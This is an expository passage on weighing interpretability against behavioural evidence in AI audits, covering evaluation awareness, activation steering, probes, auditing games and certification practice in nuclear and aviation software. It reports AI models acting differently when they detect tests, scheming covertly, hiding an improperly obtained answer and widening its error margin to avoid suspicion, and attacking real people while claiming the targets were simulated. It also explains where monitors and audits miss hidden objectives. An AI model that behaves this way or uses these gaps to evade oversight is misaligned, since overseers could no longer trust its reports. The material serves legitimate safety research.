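In current practice, internal and behavioural evidence most often conflict when a model behaves well in a test but its activations suggest that it recognises the test. Both results can be correct, so this conflict is less decisive than a reproducible counterexample to a proof, which shows that something is wrong with the proof or its assumptions. The dispute is over whether the model would behave just as well in ordinary use, and its importance depends on whether recognising the test changes what the model does.

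### Stated and unstated awareness

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts evaluation awareness as stated if the model's response or written reasoning explicitly mentions an evaluation, and as unstated if only methods that examine the model's internals suggest it.

Stated awareness of being tested is easy to count. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, that model challenged its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. High rates already interfere with evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

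Anthropic's researchers look for unstated awareness with a natural language autoencoder, a tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy, cut off partway through its layers, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to preserve information about the activation, but individual statements in it can be false.

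To measure Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Anthropic's natural language autoencoders to describe the model's internal states in text at 50 random points in each response. An AI grader then checked whether any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the resulting rates as about 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model never mentioned its suspicion in the destructive-coding test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they tried, and on seven of those ten the model never said anything about a test.

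These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. One suspicious text in 50 is enough to flag a response, so sampling more points would flag more responses. But 50 points can easily miss a brief suspicion in a long response. In a test of whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, the autoencoder detected awareness of being tested less often than the model's output stated it. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, both of which were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests or conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time.

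For later models, researchers counted different things. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, where another AI plays the user and looks for misbehaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real internal coding work, the rate was about 0.3%. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internals for each audit transcript, and a judge then decided whether awareness of the test had affected something the model chose to do. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

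The highest figure, 96%, comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility and dismiss it, so the 96% isn't directly comparable with the 43% or with Opus 4.6's 16%.

### Probes and statements that don't match

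If internal and stated awareness of being evaluated were the same thing, they should at least appear on the same prompts. Heidari and colleagues checked this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the conversation as being with a real user or an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to distinguish honesty benchmark questions from real chats. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7, where chance is 0.5.

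Next they gave each model 1,000 of the honesty questions, collected three replies to each, and had GPT-5.4 score every reply from 0 to 3 for signs that the model knew it was being tested. The correlation between the probe's reading and this score never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best from random directions in the activations.

The low correlations are less surprising than they look, because there was so little stated awareness to predict. Every model scored zero on at least 93.9% of its replies. If a fraction $p$ of replies score above zero, and one treats the score as a simple yes or no, even a perfect probe can reach a rank correlation of only

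$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

This is about 0.41 for the model that showed awareness most often (in 6.1% of replies) and about 0.07 for the model that showed it least often (in 0.17%). All 1,000 questions also came from a benchmark, so a perfect detector of tests should have given high readings on every question, and not necessarily higher ones on the few where the model stated its awareness. The failure to beat random directions is more informative, since a probe that helped to predict these statements should have done better than noise even with these limitations.

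The mismatch does show that a low rate of stated awareness is poor evidence that a model doesn't recognise its tests. An assessor also can't assume that internal measures are interchangeable. Anthropic also built a probe for Mythos Preview, found it noisy, and reported that its readings correlated only weakly with the autoencoder's. Benchmark questions also differ from chats in topic, style and length, and a probe could be detecting those differences instead of test recognition. Heidari and colleagues think their matched pairs make it unlikely that their probe mainly does this, but the benchmark questions and chats used to score it still differ in these ways.

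### What the signal permits by itself

Suppose the coding agent passed all 1,000 of its tasks, and an accurate internal measure shows that it recognised some of them as tests. In the worst case, the agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, so those runs reveal nothing about how it behaves otherwise. If it recognised a share $r$ of $n$ clean runs, only $(1-r)n$ of them still count, and the 95% upper limit $p$ on the rate of gaming in unrecognised runs comes from

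$$(1-p)^{(1-r)n} = 0.05.$$

| Share of runs the agent recognised as tests | Clean runs that still count | Upper limit on the gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 16% | 840 | 0.36% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.52% |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

The correction is small at the rates measured for Opus 4.6 and becomes serious only when the model recognises nearly every test. A trend towards rates like AISI's would therefore matter much more than the figures from early 2026.

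This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the unrecognised runs as a fair sample of all the runs, when some tests are easier to recognise than others. Mythos Preview showed especially high rates of unstated awareness in scenarios that involved its own shutdown, acting with great autonomy when the stakes are high, or coming across unethical or dangerous information during an ordinary task. Testers build such scenarios because a misaligned model might misbehave in them. The 840 runs that still count might therefore all be routine bug fixes, which would provide little evidence about sabotage.

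The measure may also miss some cases in which a model recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. These sources help to the extent that they capture the model behaving naturally, and records of real internal work probably do this best.

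Recognition of a test can also arise from ordinary training. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. The base version, which has only learned to predict text, already distinguished benchmark questions from chats, and training on example conversations sharpened the distinction. A model trained on much of the internet will naturally represent an exam question differently from a casual request. An internal signal alone therefore weakens a claim about behaviour in use, but does not show that the model is pretending.

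For the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, the judge had to connect the awareness to a choice, but did so by interpreting internal readings after the fact. To find out whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness, researchers have to change the awareness and run the test again.

### Suppressing the signal

The usual way to do this is activation steering. Researchers take pairs of prompts that are alike except that one involves a test, record the activations $h$ for each, and average the differences to get a vector:

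$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(\text{test}_i) - h(\text{no test}_i)\right).$$

Researchers then subtract a multiple of the vector $v$ from the model's activations while it works on the evaluation. If $v$ represents the model's recognition that it is being tested, the model should respond more as it would if it did not recognise the test.

Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content and to AI safety. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more frequent. The model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained only part of the improvement over them. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be reassuring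 about the model's motives, but its test scores would still be too favourable, because real users don't provide the reminder.

In a more detailed experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic made one vector for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. Suppressing them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This comparison disadvantages Mythos Preview, because the older models kept any improvement in behaviour that came from their own awareness of being tested.

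The size of the effect has varied since. Anthropic found a larger rise in deception in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that stated awareness was significantly higher than in prior models and that the model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use. It adds that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, intervened on a model's reasoning about its situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing this reasoning increased covert behaviour, and introducing reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. These opposite effects are harder to explain away than a change in one direction, because there is no obvious reason why merely confusing the model would make it more covert in one case and less covert in the other.

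The same study tested training meant to reduce scheming. Covert behaviour became rarer, but the trained models also reasoned more about their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have credited all of the improvement to the training.

When an intervention like these changes behaviour, the unmodified test score probably makes the model look better on that property than it is. The score then cannot support an absolute claim, such as "the model deceives users in fewer than 1% of conversations", though a comparative claim may still hold, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The rate measured with suppression does not estimate the rate in use either, because audit scenarios contain far more temptation than ordinary work.

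Removing a representation gives better evidence of its ordinary role than adding to it, because a strong enough push can produce a behaviour that the representation doesn't normally cause. Heidari and colleagues pushed four of their six models towards the "evaluation" side of the probe. In the three with clear results, the largest resulting increase in the average score for stated awareness was between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model, on the scale from 0 to 3. Yet the same direction had failed to predict which prompts the models would comment on.

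### Whether the intervention damages the model

When researchers alter a model's activations, it may misbehave because they have damaged it. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and intervention strength, and they excluded those combinations from the averages. Less obvious damage would be worse for a safety evaluation. A damaged model that complies with a harmful request looks just like one that has stopped treating the request as a test.

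When steering Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited the strength to roughly the highest level that kept garbled or odd outputs negligible. It also repeated the evaluation with control vectors unrelated to alignment, made from pairs such as a sentence about a train arriving and another about a train leaving. These control vectors had modest or insignificant effects, which is good evidence that the increase in misuse didn't come merely from disturbing the activations.

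The Mythos Preview results don't show that removing the vector for "this is a test" changed the model's behaviour by making it lose awareness of the test. The vector may also represent some general wariness, since a model that suspects a scenario is contrived is also suspicious of the person in it. Removing the vector could then make the model more trusting of users in every setting. That explanation would fit the results quite well, because the largest effect was on cooperation with misuse.

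Researchers could test this by applying the same suppression to requests where the model shows no sign of recognising a test. If it becomes equally compliant on those requests, the vector is affecting its caution in general. They could also compare the vector with one for ordinary suspicion of strangers, and check that the altered model still performs as well on routine programming tasks.

A small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a cleaner result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the autoencoder's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the difference between the two versions into a vector, and added it at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers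 more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The task is so simple that any damage from the intervention would have been easy to see.

Another check is to change the test instead of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. If misbehaviour rose by a similar amount after rewriting and after steering, damage from steering would be an unlikely explanation, because rewriting doesn't alter the activations directly. Rewriting can change how difficult or tempting a task is, but it is unlikely to introduce the same error as steering.

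### When suppression changes nothing

A null result may mean that awareness is harmless, or that the intervention failed to remove it. Testers should therefore measure awareness again after the intervention, preferably with a different tool from the one that supplied the vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's readings fell steadily as the steering against awareness got stronger, which suggests that the suppression was at least partly working.

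This was visible on only three of the nine alignment evaluations. On the other six, the model's stated and unstated awareness of being tested were both close to zero from the start, so there was almost nothing to suppress. A null result on those six would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A test can also be so unlikely to provoke misbehaviour that the model never misbehaves, whatever it believes.

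Small samples are another common reason for finding no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 runs with suppression and as many without. With a few hundred runs, they could detect a large effect on a common behaviour but would usually miss a doubling of a rare one.

A null result restores much of the value of the clean record if awareness demonstrably fell, the test can provoke the behaviour in some models, and the sample was large enough. This applies only to the behaviours tested. In Mythos Preview, suppressing awareness barely affected self-preservation, but that is not evidence about misuse, where the same vectors had a clear effect.

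### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Models can also behave worse in tests than in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in metagaming, or reasoning about how an evaluation works. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that the difference can partly depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that treats a warning as part of a puzzle might ignore it in a test but obey the same warning on a customer's server. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

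An assessor therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that awareness improved it. In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic estimated neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2, so readers of the 43% figure can't tell whether to raise or lower their confidence.

Internal evidence can also count in a model's favour. Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search returned the answer it was supposed to work out. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the query, which suggests that the search was an honest mistake. Features associated with cheating became active only after the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing its source and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

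A model's own statement that a situation is simulated deserves much less weight. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. The company testing the coding agent should do the same if the agent sends a secret file to an outside server and writes that the server is probably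 fake.

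## How reliably interpretability finds what testing misses

When interpretability suggests a flaw that behavioural tests didn't find, an assessor needs to know how often such interpretability results are wrong. Researchers can measure this only when they already know the right answer. They therefore train a model to have a particular hidden flaw, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and see which methods find it.

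### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same target, describe it as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training. Marks's team first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed the chocolate had therefore found an effect of the hidden objective, but not the objective itself.

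Three of the four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite this as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But the game didn't vary access to the model's internals separately from access to its training data, so it can't show which mattered.

Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. In a follow-up, AI agents replaced the human teams and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a few active features from a large learned list. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when its training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A company auditing its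 own model could search the documents directly, and an accidental flaw may have no such documents behind it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a natural language autoencoder trained only on generic text. The agents had no access to the target's training data. According to Anthropic, they found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. This is better evidence that a method can detect a hidden motive from activations alone, though it comes from a single target.

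The researchers also trained the tool at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature, which is help an ordinary auditor wouldn't have. When they trained it at a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. They extended the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The tool helped agents connect the model's odd habits to their cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of those habits.

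### Internal tools compared with better questions

A single target can't show how well a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

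| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the investigator chooses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering of the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

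The three best tools are behavioural. Each uses a second AI model to write a varied set of prompts, and without those prompts the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

How much internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on example conversations, it stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

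Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the investigator didn't follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another case, the same kind of tool helped the investigator detect a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, although it detected the bias in 15 runs with each of two behavioural tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may leave fewer clues unused.

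An internal tool can also seem useful when the auditor hasn't asked the right question. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and the success of audits based on questioning alone. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about ten listed facts. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, in most conditions with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

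Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new case, $Y$ the model's decision on it, and $W$ the output of an internal tool. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can improve the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that $W$ adds about the decision for someone who already has everything else. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, the tool adds nothing, however accurate it is.

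When models' explanations were truthful, an agent that read them predicted 81.8% of decisions, more than with any internal tool. When explanations were false or absent, agents without a tool predicted 75%. Gradient methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised this to 77.6–79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and two other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient methods' scores depended largely on whether a fact was part of the rule, while most other methods' scores depended more on which fact it was. A reading that the model represents a car's colour is not evidence that the colour affects its decision.

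Sparse autoencoders also didn't reliably help the agents in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing game, and they provided little benefit for any type of target in AuditBench. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "pragmatic turn" at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks, and name Anthropic as the main exception. They cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, or even worse than random baselines, and gave fragile results when researchers used their features to steer a model. These results are a good reason to distrust a clean result from a sparse autoencoder, but they don't count against probes, which were the better method in several of the comparisons.

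Purely behavioural audits can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which querying the models wasn't enough to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

### Flaws that are easy to find because someone planted them

All these success rates come from flaws that researchers added on purpose. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of adding them matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An auditor who only watched the models' behaviour should have found these versions about equally easy to catch.

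Internal tools did not reliably identify the quirks that researchers had trained into models. How easily a quirk could be identified varied widely with the training method, and the best training method for one tool or quirk often wasn't the best for another. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers built them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder still to detect when a fresh model had picked them up by learning from another model's answers.

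These models have only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones. But the two harder cases are probably closer to how a real flaw would arise, since developers don't normally train a finished model intensively on one bad behaviour. Detection rates for planted flaws are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often real flaws would be found.

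Whether interpretability methods are good enough depends on what the company uses them for. It might want to raise an alarm, explain a known failure, or certify that a flaw is absent.

### Raising an alarm

Probes have the best record here. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which probes distinguished honest from strategically deceptive responses. Given one response of each kind, the probes scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time (an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999). With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

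A false-alarm rate applies only to harmless responses like those used to measure it. A probe that rarely fires on recipes and travel advice might fire often on a summary of a spy novel or an honest answer about how fraud works. An auditor who plans to use a probe on agents as they work needs a rate measured on harmless agents as they work.

Even an accurately measured false-positive rate of 1% can produce many false alarms. If the probe that flagged 12 of the coding agent's 1,000 tasks fires on 1% of harmless runs, the company should expect about ten alarms from an agent that never cheats, so the 12 flags are little evidence of cheating. If 100 of a million daily responses were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

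Performance can also collapse when the target changes slightly, as it did when HACKTRACE monitors trained on successful exploits had to detect attempted ones. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% in either direction.

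A company can tolerate these errors if somebody checks the alarms. Reviewers can read the twelve flagged runs in an afternoon, but for a million responses a day, the company would need a second filter, such as an AI model that reads each flagged transcript. Natural language autoencoders require too much computation to be the first filter, because they generate hundreds of tokens about every activation they read. Engineers could instead apply them to the few cases that remain after filtering.

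Internal evidence is therefore good enough to reopen a question that a clean test seemed to settle, but not to decide the answer. If the probe fires and careful reviewers find an abandoned shortcut in the files, the company has learned something that its tests missed. If they find nothing, the probe's result is only a reason to investigate further, though a company might reasonably pause a deployment over it when the possible harm is severe.

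### Explaining a known failure

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it switched to Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder and found descriptions of a Russian-speaking user well before the first Russian word, and before anything in the prompt that might suggest one. This led them to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

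The method worked well here because the researchers could check the idea it produced against the data, but they may not have needed the method to come up with that idea. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, wrote short descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the same research, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This result may slightly overstate how well the models can guess, because whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and could have unintentionally included the most relevant details.

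Their main experiment is more worrying for interpretability, because it used behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B read a short program and gave the wrong range for a function that picks random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts because the function's inputs had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

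Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment and collected thousands of edits with known effects. They asked an AI agent to predict whether each edit would substantially change the model's behaviour. The agent always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of the tools helped. The agent's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

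The same kinds of tool had helped with planted flaws, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. A model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word during an unrelated conversation, so the auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural error is usually something in the prompt, such as the name "max", which the model can be expected to represent anyway. The auditor needs to know whether that part of the prompt caused the error, but the autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

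The experiment excluded methods that alter a model's activations, because using them is close to running an edited prompt. It also covered only behaviour that an edited prompt can explain. Engineers can investigate such behaviour for a dollar or two without any internal tool, and internal tools would be most valuable for behaviour that no prompt edit can explain. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, because researchers can't check a tool's answers there and have little reason to trust one that failed on cases they could check.

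Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rewarding these autoencoders for accurate reconstruction doesn't make their descriptions true. Suppose an autoencoder describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half of that description may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second half could be missing or false without changing the score. But an auditor mostly wants the second half, because it explains what the activation does.

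The original research provides some evidence for this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards claims for closeness to the text's subject, and that true claims score well because they tend to be closest. The rate of false claims about the text also stayed roughly flat during training, although it should have fallen if the score rewarded truth.

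The best reply is that researchers can test a description by editing it and steering the model with the difference, as in the experiment with odd and even numbers. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the autoencoder's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, the plan changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such experiments as evidence, but point out that the support for the explanation comes from the model's changed output, not from the reconstruction score.

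They would have auditors report what identifies an activation separately from what the activation supposedly does, and label the supposed function a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. Auditors would also publish how often the tool's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on the claims they can't check. This would take little effort and would keep auditors from presenting a fluent but untested explanation as established fact in a safety case.

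### Certifying absence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as leads and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where it matters most, on models about to be released, because researchers know whether a model has a hidden objective only if they planted one. Their objection seems too pessimistic about positive findings. If a description suggests that a model secretly favours one company, testers can construct situations that would reveal such a preference. But when a tool finds nothing, testers have no specific suspicion to check, and the auditor has to rely on the tool's detection rate.

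Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability $q$ that a model has a hidden flaw. A method detects a share $d$ of such flaws and never accuses a model without one. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

The table applies this to an initial probability of 10%.

| Method and target | Detection rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder in the auditing game, without training data | 15% | 8.6% |
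| Average of all tools on AuditBench's hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Average of the internal tools on AuditBench's easiest models | 46.9% | 5.6% |
| Best behavioural tool across all AuditBench models | 58.0% | 4.5% |

None of these results comes close to showing that a model is free of flaws. The detection rates were measured on planted flaws and are probably lower for flaws that weren't planted. Some tools may also be unable to detect certain flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a back door may be unable to put the trigger into words, in which case an autoencoder that works by putting activations into words could miss it.

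If each run of the audit has an independent 15% chance of finding the hidden motive, 20 runs have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. However, only about three of the 20 reports would be right, and a company that didn't already know the motive couldn't tell which three. AuditBench avoids this problem by accepting any correct guess out of ten. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, so it also can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

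Developers could measure missed flaws and false alarms more realistically with models they already have. The version of Opus 4.6 that slipped into Russian had a real flaw that nobody planted, and its cause is now known. A laboratory could collect such versions, mix them with others that lack the flaw, and give them to auditors who don't know about these cases. The collection would contain few flaws as serious as a hidden objective, and only flaws that somebody eventually found. It would still give auditors their first detection rate for accidental flaws, along with a false-alarm rate.

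## Whether fixed rules or case-by-case judgement have served better

Detection and false-alarm rates would make conflicts between methods easier to settle, but somebody would still have to decide what to do. An organisation can set a rule in advance or leave assessors to judge each case. Nuclear power, defence, aviation and medicine have decades of experience with both approaches. Their record consists mostly of rules that people adopted, mistakes that followed and exceptions that they added later, so it is not a controlled comparison.

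### Nuclear power and defence

The UK Ministry of Defence began with a strict rule. Its 1991 interim standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, required contractors to write formal specifications and carry out proofs. For the most critical software, the 1997 version paired logical proof with a probabilistic claim based on statistical testing, so contractors with a strong proof still had to test.

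Some evidence suggests that pairing proof with testing was sensible. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond, Chapman and Pryor, 2000) describes one of the first projects under the 1991 rules, which produced software that helps naval crews judge whether a helicopter can operate safely from a ship. Proofs about the specification found roughly 16% of the faults for about 2.5% of the effort. Unit testing, which checks small pieces of code separately, found about the same share for ten times the effort. But testing the whole system still found about a fifth of the faults after most of the proofs were complete.

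In 2004 the ministry moved to a more flexible standard, under which contractors choose their methods and argue that the result is safe. Its guidance kept a mild ranking of arguments, with deductive ones first, then those that extrapolate from evidence, then those that rely on expert judgement. Serious failures of such software are too rare, and the systems too different, to tell whether the change improved safety.

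Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two kinds of evidence when a reactor's safety depends on software. The first is evidence of "production excellence", which means good practice from specification to final testing. The second comes from "independent confidence-building measures", in which people outside the supplier's team analyse and test the finished product. If inspectors find a weakness in production, the operator has to add measures that address it. The operator must provide both kinds of evidence, but inspectors use judgement to decide what would make up for a flaw in either.

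Assessors have been stricter about failed tests than the statistics require. A longer run of successes can statistically make up for one failure, but in practice assessors would still refuse a protection system that failed its acceptance test. This strictness can exclude reliable systems. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than the target for the reactor software described earlier, but it has a 39% chance of failing at least once in that software's test of 5,000 demands.

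The practice is still reasonable, because a failure reveals a specific design fault that engineers can usually find and remove. A failure also undermines the claim that the developers worked carefully. An operator who knew about the fault and ran the reactor anyway would struggle to defend that decision after an accident.

### When proof can replace tests in aviation

Under DO-178C, the main guidance on airborne software, developers have to meet a list of objectives that gets longer as the consequences of failure get worse. DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, lets them meet some of these objectives by proof instead of testing. The conditions are demanding:

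- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- Engineers must state and justify every assumption.
- If the proof is about source code, they must show that it also holds for the compiled program.

A useful side effect of testing is that engineers can measure which code the tests reached and notice code that nobody intended. A developer who replaces tests with proofs must therefore show in other ways that the requirements are complete and the program contains no unintended code. The developer must still run some tests on the actual processor. Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests since the A380.

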